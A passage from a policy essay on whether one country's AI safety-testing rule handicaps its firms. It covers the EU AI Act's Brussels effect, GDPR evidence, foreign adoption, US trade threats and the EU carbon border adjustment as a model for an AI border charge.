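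Outside A, the result depends on what A's firm can confine to its home market. If it releases new models abroad while A's officials are still testing them, it keeps its six-month lead there too. But some requirements apply to the model itself, so the cost of meeting them can't be confined to A. A developer can't document its training data for one country only, and it may not want to maintain a safer version for A and a faster one for everyone else. If A's firm holds back every release until the tests are over, its lead in the other $50bn of the market shrinks to three months. The three-point loss of market share from the earlier example would then cost it $1.5bn of sales a year instead of $3bn. B's firm can avoid A's rules altogether by staying out of A, but A's firm can hardly abandon its largest market.

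The rule does little about the military lead or about danger that arises elsewhere. B's firm can still train any model it likes and sell it to the rest of the world, and B's army can use it. The rule reduces the reward for racing only by the cost of the tests, at most $1bn a year, which is unlikely to deter a government that thinks superintelligence is within reach.

### AI products that companies kept out of the EU

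Companies have in fact delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, although mostly because of older laws on privacy and competition.

| Product | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Blocked from March 31 to April 28, 2023 | The privacy authority objected to OpenAI's use of personal data and lack of age checks |
| Google's Bard | Opened in 180 countries on May 10, 2023, and in the EU on July 13 | Ireland's regulator had not received Google's privacy assessment |
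| Meta AI | Postponed in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Ireland's regulator asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts yet |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched in the US in October 2024 and in the EU in March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy | Blocked on January 30, 2025 | The privacy authority found the company's answers insufficient |

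The American products in the table all arrived within a year, as the break-even calculation predicts for a market as large as the EU. The companies' explanations for the delays may be biased, because a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. When Apple announced its postponement in June 2024, the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, took it as an admission that the company wanted to offer AI only where it did not have to let competitors in. The cases are weak evidence about the AI Act because they all predate its duties for general-purpose models.

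In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its Llama models that handle both images and text in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The license for Llama 3.2, published that September, denied companies based in the EU the rights to these models but let Europeans use finished products that contained them. An American company could therefore build an app on one of the models and sell it in Paris, while a French competitor could not. To avoid this, a legislature could bar suppliers from discriminating against domestic companies in their licenses, though a developer could respond by withholding the model from everyone.

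Rules are hard to enforce against a foreign company with no local representative, as DeepSeek's case shows. The company told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed, but DeepSeek had no local office to inspect or bank account to seize. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. App stores and cloud companies have offices and assets in Europe, so A's rule would be easier to enforce if it also forbade them to carry a model that had not passed the tests.

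### Whether equal rules weigh equally

A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a smaller company. If A's firm sells $30bn a year at home, the $1bn cost of testing is 3.3% of those sales. For B's firm, with $8bn of sales in A, it is 12.5%. A new company in A with sales of $500m could not pay it. The rule might therefore protect A's leading developer from foreign rivals and from start-ups in its own country.

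The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018 to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. Profits fell by about 8% on average at the companies exposed to the law. They fell by nearly twice as much at small technology companies, while the largest technology companies showed no significant loss.

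Other studies found that the law left fewer competitors. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg looked at the outside companies that websites hire for advertising and for measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies, concentration among them had risen by 17%, and Google had gained market share relative to its rivals. By the end of the year, websites were using as many of these companies as before the law.

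The GDPR also seems to have burdened European companies more than American ones, although both must obey it when they serve Europeans. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that within two years European companies were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones and doing 15% less computing. A likely reason is that most of a European company's customers are in Europe, so the law covers nearly all of its business. An American company can often keep its European customers' data separate and handle the rest as before. A's firm is in the same position as the European companies to the extent that it depends more on A's market than B's firm does.

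These results probably overstate the danger for a rule on frontier models. The GDPR applies to millions of businesses, including small ones, while only a few dozen companies in the world could train a model near the frontier, and a start-up that builds on somebody else's model would not have to repeat the tests. The effect on concentration could still matter among developers, because there are so few of them.

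Country A could reduce the burden of testing costs on smaller firms by running the tests itself and charging developers in proportion to their sales. If the government spent $2bn a year testing both firms' models and recovered the money through a 4% charge on all frontier AI sales in A, each firm would keep 16 cents of every dollar instead of 20. Firms would not need to reach a minimum size to enter the market, and foreign and domestic firms would pay the same rate. The charge would have to rise if many small developers asked for tests, and it could not cover the time developers' own engineers spend fixing the problems officials find.

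## When foreign companies and governments adopt the rules

Country A's tests cover only what firms sell in A. In the other half of the $100bn market, A's firm must compete with B's firm, which can sell a model that officials haven't tested. A's firm would be at less of a disadvantage if B's firm chose to sell the tested model everywhere, or if other governments passed the same rule. European laws have spread in both ways. After the GDPR took effect, websites outside Europe began asking visitors for permission to track them, and Brazil passed a similar privacy law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect.

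Greenleaf notes in *EU AI Act* that, besides these de facto and de jure forms, people use "Brussels effect" for EU laws that bind foreign companies directly and for treaties or technical standards that incorporate EU policy. A foreign company that follows the AI Act in Paris may simply be obeying the law, since the Act covers foreign suppliers. Its behavior is evidence of a de facto Brussels effect only if it also follows the Act's rules in Chicago, where it is not required to.

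### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory predicts that companies will apply a rule worldwide when five conditions hold:

- **Market size.** The market is too valuable to abandon.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Officials have the expertise and the powers to enforce the rule.
- **Stringency.** The rule is stricter than others, so a product that satisfies it is legal almost everywhere.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rule applies to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
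- **Non-divisibility.** Making one version for this market and another for the rest costs too much.

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and most of the American AI products that companies held back from it arrived within a year. The market is large enough that any developer that sells subscriptions has a reason to follow EU rules. A developer that gives its models away and earns little in Europe has less to lose by ignoring them.

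The EU's regulatory capacity is harder to judge. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) thought the EU had enough because it had hired AI experts and could draw on decades of product-safety law. Since then, the Commission has struggled to keep to its own timetable. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in a September 2026 briefing that draft guidelines on high-risk systems had arrived only weeks before the original deadline, and that the technical standards still did not exist.

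Almada and Radu judged in February 2024 that the EU's AI Act was stricter than other countries' rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. That is probably still true among laws in force. But the proposed US MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the EU mostly leaves testing to the developer. If the US bill passed, developers would have reason to build to the American standard, and Europe would use models built to that standard.

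A market-access rule is harder to avoid than a rule that covers only developers based in the country, because laboratories can leave but most consumers stay. Companies may still try to qualify for a lighter category of the same law. Almada and Radu point out that under the EU's AI Act, a provider can declare its own system not to be high-risk, whereas the systemic-risk category depends on computing power or a Commission decision. Even that category has a gap for distilled models. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines do not count the computing power that went into the model they learned from.

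### Which duties a company can confine to one market

The most disputed condition is non-divisibility. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) summarizes two opposing views. Christoph argues that the GDPR made companies rebuild their databases and consent systems, after which a laxer parallel system made no economic sense. AI is different, in Christoph's view, because a provider can use the same trained model everywhere and cheaply give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, apply to the model itself. Because customizing a model for each market is expensive, Iradukunda argues, companies that sign the Code will follow it everywhere.

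Both can be right because they concern different duties. Christoph even makes an exception for frontier models if the law starts to require changes to the model.

| Duty | Can a company confine it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Documents for customers and officials | Yes, it chooses who receives them |
| Public summary of training data | No, anyone can read it |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No, the results describe the model wherever it runs |
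| Waiting for the results before release | Yes, it can release the model elsewhere first |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Filters that block questions or answers | Yes, it can switch them on by location |
| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | No, a thief needs only one badly guarded copy |
| Reporting serious incidents | Yes |

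Only some of the duties in "testing before release" thus spread to other countries. If B's firm learns from A's tests that its model can help someone make a pathogen, it knows this about the product it sells worldwide. To limit the fix to A, the firm would have to run two versions of the model, but it can limit the three-month wait to A at almost no cost. A legislature that wants its rule to spread should therefore specify what a model must refuse and how well the developer must guard the model, rather than rely on a waiting period.

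Running two versions of a model is expensive partly because serving different models in different regions often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power, according to Slaughter and May. A company with a single model can send each request to whichever data center has room, and it loses some of that flexibility when Europeans need their own version. Almada and Radu add that most AI products are built from a few large companies' models, so a smaller firm can't easily produce its own European variant.

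Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks AI is much easier to split into national versions than this suggests. Social networks gain from having everyone on the same system, but AI applications work more like plug-ins, so a carmaker or software company can swap one model for another and tailor its product to each country. This argument is persuasive for applications but weaker for the frontier model underneath, which a developer trains once at great cost.

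The running example shows roughly when a firm would sell separate versions of its product. Suppose A's officials require a model to refuse certain dangerous requests, and a model that refuses them would lose 5% of its sales outside A. B's firm sells $12bn a year outside A and keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, so selling the safer model everywhere would cost it $120m a year in profit. If a second version costs $300m a year to train, test and run, B's firm should sell the safer one worldwide. Its annual sales outside A would have to exceed $30bn before two versions paid off.

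If the refusals drove away 15% of those sales instead, the lost profit would be $360m, and B's firm would keep a laxer version for the rest of the world. So the Brussels effect works best for rules that cost little in lost sales, which are also the rules that handicap a country least. A's own firm can make the same choice, which limits its disadvantage. Both firms will sell the safer model abroad if a second version is too expensive for them, and a laxer one if it is worthwhile. A's firm is worst off against a rival that sells nothing in A, because that rival needs only the laxer version.

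### The forecasts of 2022 and what companies did

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the most detailed forecast while the Act was still a proposal. They expected parts of the Act to spread through both companies and foreign laws. They thought the rules for high-risk systems, which they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market, were the most likely to spread, especially those for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology. They thought the rules for credit scoring and government systems were less likely to spread because those markets are more regional. They also thought the Act might affect foundation models (large general-purpose models), even though the proposal had no special rules for them.

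Alex Engler was more doubtful. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022), he reasoned from how companies make their products. A factory that builds robot arms for several continents saves money by running one production line, so it would probably follow the EU's rules everywhere. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on a single worldwide network and would be hard to divide by region. But a contractor that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the Act in Europe and skip its expensive requirements elsewhere. Engler also doubted that Brussels would act alone, since foreign companies and governments influence the international bodies that write technical standards.

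The main part of each forecast can't be tested yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. One smaller prediction has come true. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would also label AI-generated content outside Europe, because removing the labels could look dishonest. Engler expected websites to adopt the Act's chatbot notices worldwide because they are trivial to add.

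In August 2026 Anthropic began marking the output of its Claude models. It marks text with a statistical pattern, created by slightly influencing the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of supported models launched in the EU from August 2 "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide." According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the company said the change was meant to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires such marks. Customers cannot turn the watermark off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.

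The watermark is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer applying the Act worldwide. Slaughter and May suspect that Anthropic wanted to avoid the computing cost of serving a separate model by region, which would make the watermark a good example of non-divisibility. Fear of looking dishonest was probably not the motive. Some users were angry that a law changed the text they received, but the watermark doesn't delay a release or remove a profitable ability, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a costly safety rule outside Europe.

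Companies have split over the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI rejected most of it as harmful to innovation. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that developers who do not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show how they have done so.

### Counting the companies that cite the Act

In 2026, the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity connected to the news company, published a broader analysis of 2,973 companies around the world. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that, of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of this foreign group, the largest share of any country.

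The percentage overstates the effect. Only 13% of the companies (about 386) have any formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% (about 205) cite the Act, and 47% of those that cite it (roughly 96) are foreign. Foreign companies that cite the Act therefore make up about 3% of the sample, and perhaps 34 of them are from the United States. The foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

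Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The location of a company's headquarters can't establish whether it has that obligation. An American software company with customers in Germany may well fall under the Act, so it would be expected to mention the Act in its disclosures. To find a de facto Brussels effect, researchers would have to compare what each company does for customers inside and outside the EU.

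Citing a law also does not mean complying with it. The foreign companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. But across the whole sample, only 12.4% have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. The Brussels Times opinion piece *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* uses the study to argue that it is, but concedes that influence and impact are different.

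Evidence from AI developers' own documents is even weaker. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still used the GDPR's vocabulary, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. A privacy policy is an unlikely place to find evidence of compliance with a safety law, so the result is better evidence of the GDPR's lasting influence than of the AI Act's failure.

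### Governments that have copied the Act

Few legislatures have modeled their AI rules closely on the EU's. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* surveyed legislatures country by country, but some of the bills it describes have since advanced or failed.

| Government | What it has done |
|---|---|
| Norway | Is incorporating the Act into national law |
| South Korea | Passed a law in December 2024 with risk categories and transparency duties, but no heavy inspection before launch |
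| Peru | Passed AI laws that resemble the Act, with weak oversight |
| Brazil | Senate approved a bill with EU-style risk categories in December 2024; still a bill in September 2026 |
| Canada | A similar bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Switzerland | Chose targeted changes to existing laws |
| UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand | Rely mainly on guidance, voluntary frameworks or existing laws |
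| India, South Africa | Prefer rules for particular sectors |

Norway is a special case because it belongs to the EU's single market by treaty. The text of South Korea's law looks similar to the Act, but its largest fine is 30m won, about €21,000, far below the EU's maximum. CEPA attributes the lack of imitators to the Act's complexity and the cost of compliance before launch. Governments also tend to see more benefits in AI than they saw in the misuse of personal data.

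Schwab and colleagues mapped rules relevant to frontier models in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Existing duties mostly apply to companies that use AI, or to platforms and banks that other regulators already supervise.

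Governments have thus adopted the EU's terminology much more readily than its duties on developers. If A were in the EU's position, B's firm could sell an untested model in nearly all of these other markets. That could change, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for providers that are among the most demanding in the sample.

Treaties are another way to spread rules abroad. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 members, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Almada and Radu describe how the EU instructed its negotiators to keep the text compatible with its AI Act. Eleven countries from outside the organization took part in the negotiations, none of them African.

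### Whether other countries should want the EU's rules

Almada and Radu expected the Act to spread to some extent and worried about the consequences, which they call a side effect. The EU wrote the Act as a product-safety law, partly because its treaties give it clear powers over the single market. Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a machine that might crush a hand, but it protects democracy and the right to equal treatment poorly, because small wrongs accumulate and are hard to measure. A country that copied the Act could wrongly believe it had protected them.

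The objection is weaker for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, because testers can check before release whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. But a country that copies a rule still copies its mistakes, and the EU's computing threshold is a mistake that A should not export.

Crum questions whether the EU should expect to set the standard. Experimentalist governance, as political scientists call it, is when several governments try different rules for the same problem and borrow what works. Crum thinks this fits the Act better than the Brussels effect does, because the Act leaves so much to later standards and codes and nobody yet knows which rules will work. This is sensible advice for a legislature drafting a first law, but it assumes that other governments are trying something comparable, and the mapping suggests that few of them are doing so on testing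 frontier models.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, is harsher. Its paper *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries have no vote on these laws but adopt them to keep access to the European market, and that their small firms then struggle with costs that large Western companies can afford. The paper's best evidence is the EU's system for deciding which countries protect personal data well enough to receive it freely. Of the 16 such decisions in force when the paper was written, only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South.

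Some of its economic evidence is less convincing. It cites a study linking data restrictions to a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018, but companies did not have to comply with the GDPR until May 2018. Its own account of AI law also weakens the charge of coercion, because India and South Africa declined to copy the Act. The concern about cost is still fair, but A's legislature could address it by letting smaller countries rely on A's test results instead of paying for their own testing agencies.

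### American trade threats against EU digital rules

The United States has tried to stop EU digital rules from applying to its companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In September, after the European Commission fined Google €2.95bn over its advertising business, he threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section lets the US government retaliate, usually with tariffs, against foreign practices it finds unfair to American commerce.

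The threats grew in 2026. In late June, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with Washington, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes American technology companies' digital services (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, members of Congress urged him to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google another €890m, this time for favoring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could direct users to cheaper offers. On July 24 Trump said the United States would open a Section 301 investigation at once and expected to impose high tariffs, Feng Difan (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

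The second Google fine shows that a year of threats had not stopped enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. The threats' influence on the AI Act is harder to determine. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, and Crum writes that American pressure, together with similar demands from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider a pause in 2025. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) attributes the delay to lobbying by industry and member states. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* recounts that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also wanted to pause those rules. The missing technical standards were a separate reason for delay.

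The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which affect American laboratories most directly. Those would have been the obvious duties to postpone if pressure from Washington had been the main cause of the delay. Nine days after Trump's July threat, the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models, though the threats could still make officials reluctant to use it. Anton Leicht, a skeptic whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

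A smaller economy may not be able to hold out as the EU has. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Retaliation also tends to hurt people outside the dispute. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist whom Feng interviewed, warned that a fight over technology platforms could end with tariffs on unrelated European exporters. Before A passes its rule, its legislature should therefore consider how much A's farmers and manufacturers sell to B, as well as how much B's firm sells in A.

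## The EU carbon border adjustment as a model for AI

Climate policy, like AI regulation, faces the objection that it handicaps a country that acts alone. Since 2005 the EU's Emissions Trading System has required factories and power plants to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A steelmaker in Germany therefore bears a cost that a steelmaker in India may not. If customers switch to Indian steel, Germany loses the business and the emissions continue in India.

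For years the EU dealt with this by giving exposed industries most of their allowances free. It is now replacing the free allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods. The legal basis is *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), which lawmakers simplified in October 2025. CBAM lets a foreign company sell steel in the EU however high the emissions from making it, provided that the importer pays for the carbon, whereas a market-access rule would exclude a company that did not meet the standard.

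### How the EU charges for imported emissions

CBAM covers cement, iron and steel, aluminum, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Most importers of 50 tonnes or less a year are exempt. The others need authorization and must declare the emissions from making their goods. They can use the foreign factory's actual figures, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or default values that the Commission sets by country. For most goods, the Commission adds a markup to the default values of 10% in 2026, rising to 30% from 2028, according to *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026* (2026), a guide from the Indian consultancy GreenSutra.

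The importer then buys one certificate per tonne of emissions, at a price that follows the EU carbon market. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* lists a price of €75.36 for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 for the second quarter and €82.32 for the third.

European steelmakers still receive some free allowances, so importers get a matching deduction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets this deduction as the weight of the goods multiplied by a benchmark for emissions per tonne and by the share of free allowances that European producers keep, which is 97.5% in 2026. The formula also includes a correction factor, which is 1 in this example. The default benchmark for hot-rolled steel from a blast furnace is 1.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel.

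Suppose a company imported 100 tonnes of this steel in the first quarter, and making each tonne emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide:

- Total emissions are 100 × 2 = 200 tonnes.
- The deduction is 100 × 1.37 × 0.975 = 133.6 tonnes.
- The importer needs 200 − 133.6 = 66.4 certificates.
- At €75.36 each, they cost about €5,006.

It is easy to assume that the importer pays for only 2.5% of the emissions, which would be five certificates and €377. But the deduction depends on the benchmark, so a factory that emits more than the benchmark pays for all of the excess. (An importer that declares actual emissions would also adjust the benchmark to the factory's process and materials, which this example ignores.)

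The importer can also deduct a carbon price the producer has paid abroad. If the steelmaker had paid its own government €10 for each of the 200 tonnes, or €2,000, the importer would need 26.5 fewer certificates and owe the EU about €3,006. The total carbon cost would still be €5,006, but the exporting country would keep €2,000 of it.

The bill grows as the free allowances end. With the same steel and the same certificate price, it would be:

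| Year of import | Share of free allowances left | Certificates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 66.4 | €5,006 |
| 2028 | 90% | 76.7 | €5,780 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 129.4 | €9,755 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 163.7 | €12,336 |
| 2034 | 0% | 200 | €15,072 |

Pressure from European industry may change the schedule. In July 2026 the Commission proposed keeping some free allowances in these sectors until 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The Parliament's lead negotiator also wants more free allowances, and Neder (2026), in *EU ETS amendments*, criticizes both plans for weakening the carbon market. Neither plan is law yet, but because importers' deductions follow the free allowances, a delay would also keep the charge on foreign steel low for longer.

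CBAM's penalty rule would be useful in any AI law. An importer that hands in too few certificates pays a penalty for each missing one and still owes the certificates. Under a similar rule, B's firm could no longer save money by paying a fine and skipping A's tests.

### How much carbon leakage there was

Economists usually express leakage as a ratio. If the EU cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes as a result, leakage is 14%. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies, most of which simulated the world economy with and without a climate policy. Leakage averaged 14% without a border charge and 6% with one.

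Studies of what companies actually did found less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that trade had shifted more in industries with higher carbon costs. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (2022), by Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, used emissions that multinationals reported by region between 2007 and 2014 and found no sign that companies had moved emissions out of Europe. But allowances were cheap in those years and factories got many of them free, so we can't infer from these results what would happen at €75 a tonne without protection.

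A legislator could fairly conclude from a 14% leakage rate that people exaggerate how readily industry moves, but the same rate would be less reassuring for AI. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a carbon policy with 14% leakage still delivers 86% of its benefit. If the danger from AI is a single catastrophic system, one project that moves abroad could cancel most of the benefit of restraining all the others.

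CBAM's effect on leakage is still unknown. Importers have owed money on their goods since January 2026, but they cannot buy certificates until February 1, 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Their first declarations are due in September 2027, and the Commission must report on leakage and evasion before January 2028. But importers already have a large incentive to report verified emissions. On default values, a tonne of Indian hot-rolled steel needs 3.372 certificates, which cost €254 at the first-quarter price. Certificates for the steel in the example above, with verified emissions of two tonnes, cost €50.

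### How other governments responded

Russia opened a dispute against CBAM at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, and that July the BRICS countries, which include China and India, condemned such charges as discriminatory. India has also looked for other customers for its steel and adopted a classification of "green steel", according to Eco-Business' *Rethinking Europe's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, an opinion piece in favour of postponing enforcement until 2028.

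Several of the countries with the most to lose have carbon prices that their exporters can deduct. Turkey is the second-largest exporter of the covered goods to the EU by weight (Oral 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). In November 2026 the Commission recognized Turkey's new emissions trading system, along with systems in China, India, South Korea and the UK (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Recognition does not guarantee a large deduction, because the importer must subtract any free allowances and rebates the producer received.

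Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* finds that countries have made more use of carbon pricing since the EU turned to border charges. CBAM may have contributed, because its deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives other governments a reason to collect the money themselves. But China was running regional carbon markets a decade before CBAM, so CBAM can't explain all of the increase.

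The United States has no national carbon price to deduct. It pressed for concessions instead, and in a joint trade statement in August 2025 the EU promised additional flexibility for American exporters. Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag (2026), in *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution*, estimate that CBAM could cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They propose a fee that exporters could choose to pay in the United States, so that the money would support American manufacturing. The EU's November rules seem to exclude such a fee because, as Haas describes them, a foreign carbon price counts only if it is compulsory and applies to goods sold domestically as well as to exports.

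### What an AI charge would measure

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for an AI border adjustment, although several papers come close. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes limiting the computation that companies use to run their models, in order to save energy. It uses the term "AI leakage" for companies moving abroad to avoid buying allowances, and would prevent it by giving the allowances away, an approach that the EU is now phasing out for steel. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centers would drive computation abroad, and suggests taxing consumption instead because customers are harder to move. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose international standards for civilian AI, but would back them with import bans, which are more like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol than a border charge.

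The EU can measure emissions from both steel and cement in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The designer of an AI charge would have to choose a unit, and each candidate has a serious flaw.

| Unit | Why A might choose it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | It is a single number, and records of it exist | An efficient model can be dangerous and pay little |
| Money spent on safety | It matches the handicap to A's own firm | A company can inflate it or spend it badly |
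| Tests passed | It is closest to what A cares about | A pass or a fail has no natural price |

Computing power is a poor basis for the charge because it has the same problem that DeepSeek's V3 exposed in the AI Act's threshold. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that companies would restructure around any cutoff based on it. Compliance spending is no better as a basis for crediting foreign rules. If country A deducted from its border charge what country B's firm had spent on government reviews at home, and those reviews covered political content, as China's do, A might be subsidizing censorship.

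Tests passed are the most sensible unit, and in one respect they are easier to verify than carbon. An inspector cannot tell from a steel coil how much coal went into it, so someone has to visit the factory. Testing a model can reveal many of its dangerous abilities, so A's officials could repeat a sample of the developer's tests. An accredited laboratory could certify the rest, as verifiers do for CBAM. If a developer supplied no certificate, officials could treat it as having run no tests and add a markup like the one CBAM applies to default emissions. They would still need to inspect the company to learn how well it guards its parameters.

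If A chose computing power instead, the best evidence would come from the companies that rent it out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that these companies could record their customers' use and verify it for regulators, but warns that developers could move their work to countries with laxer rules. B's firm might own its data centers, in which case A would have to rely on what the firm reported.

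### What counts as an import when nothing crosses a border

Customs officers can weigh imported steel, but when a customer in A uses a model running in a data center in B, only a question and an answer cross the border, so customs declarations are useless. Tax authorities already handle digital services another way. The EU collects value-added tax on them where the customer lives, and foreign sellers must register and identify the customer's location from evidence such as a billing address. A could define an import as a paid subscription or paid connection to a model by a customer in A, and collect the charge from the seller every quarter.

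Two kinds of import would escape this definition. A free download has no price, so a percentage charge on it is zero. And a foreign company might build a model into accounting software or a car and sell the finished product in A. CBAM has the same problem with steel. A European manufacturer pays more for its steel, while a foreign competitor can ship in a finished machine that the charge doesn't cover. If A taxed models but not products containing them, its software companies would be worse off than before. Extending the charge to those products would require estimating how much of a car's price is due to the AI inside it.

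Firms could also evade an AI border rule in much the same way as the carbon one. The Commission has to watch for resource shuffling, in which a foreign producer sends its cleanest steel to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere, without cutting its total emissions. B's firm could sell a tested model in A and an untested one everywhere else.

### What a matching charge equalizes

In the version of the running example where A's safety rule applies only to its own developer, A's firm spends $1bn a year on tests. If it sells $30bn a year at home and $20bn abroad, the tests cost it two cents per dollar of sales. A's legislature then adds a 2% charge on foreign AI. B's firm sells $8bn a year in A, so it pays $160m a year.

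| | A's firm | B's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in A | $30bn | $8bn |
| Safety cost or charge on those sales | $600m | $160m |
| Cost per dollar sold in A | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Sales elsewhere | $20bn | $12bn |
| Safety cost or charge on those sales | $400m | $0 |
| Cost per dollar sold elsewhere | 2 cents | 0 cents |

The charge removes the cost difference within A but not in other countries, where A's firm still bears $400m a year that its rival does not. Border charges generally have this limit. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Border Adjustments* describes their purpose as keeping producers competitive "in their domestic markets". The EU's charge has the same limit, and every two years the Commission must assess whether European exporters are losing business to producers that pay no carbon price.

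A could close the gap by refunding the $400m to its firm. WTO rules forbid most export subsidies for goods, which is one reason the EU has been cautious. Those rules do not cover services, so A may have more freedom if its taxpayers are willing to pay.

Neither the charge nor the refund makes up for the three-month delay. The delay could cost A's firm $3bn in sales a year, or $600m in profit at 20 cents per dollar of sales, so a large part of the handicap remains even at home, despite the charge.

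It also leaves people in A exposed to untested models. With carbon, paying is an acceptable alternative to cutting emissions because somebody else in the system can do so more cheaply, but nobody else's tests make B's model safer. If A let B's firm deduct its spending on tests from the charge, the firm would have a financial reason to spend only up to $160m. To make the full $1bn of tests worthwhile, the charge would have to rise to 12.5% of the firm's sales in A, more than six times what A's own firm bears.

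A country too small to insist on $1bn of tests could still collect the 2% charge without driving foreign firms away. But the money would do little to protect it unless the country spent it on something like testing the models itself.

### Whether trade law would allow the charge

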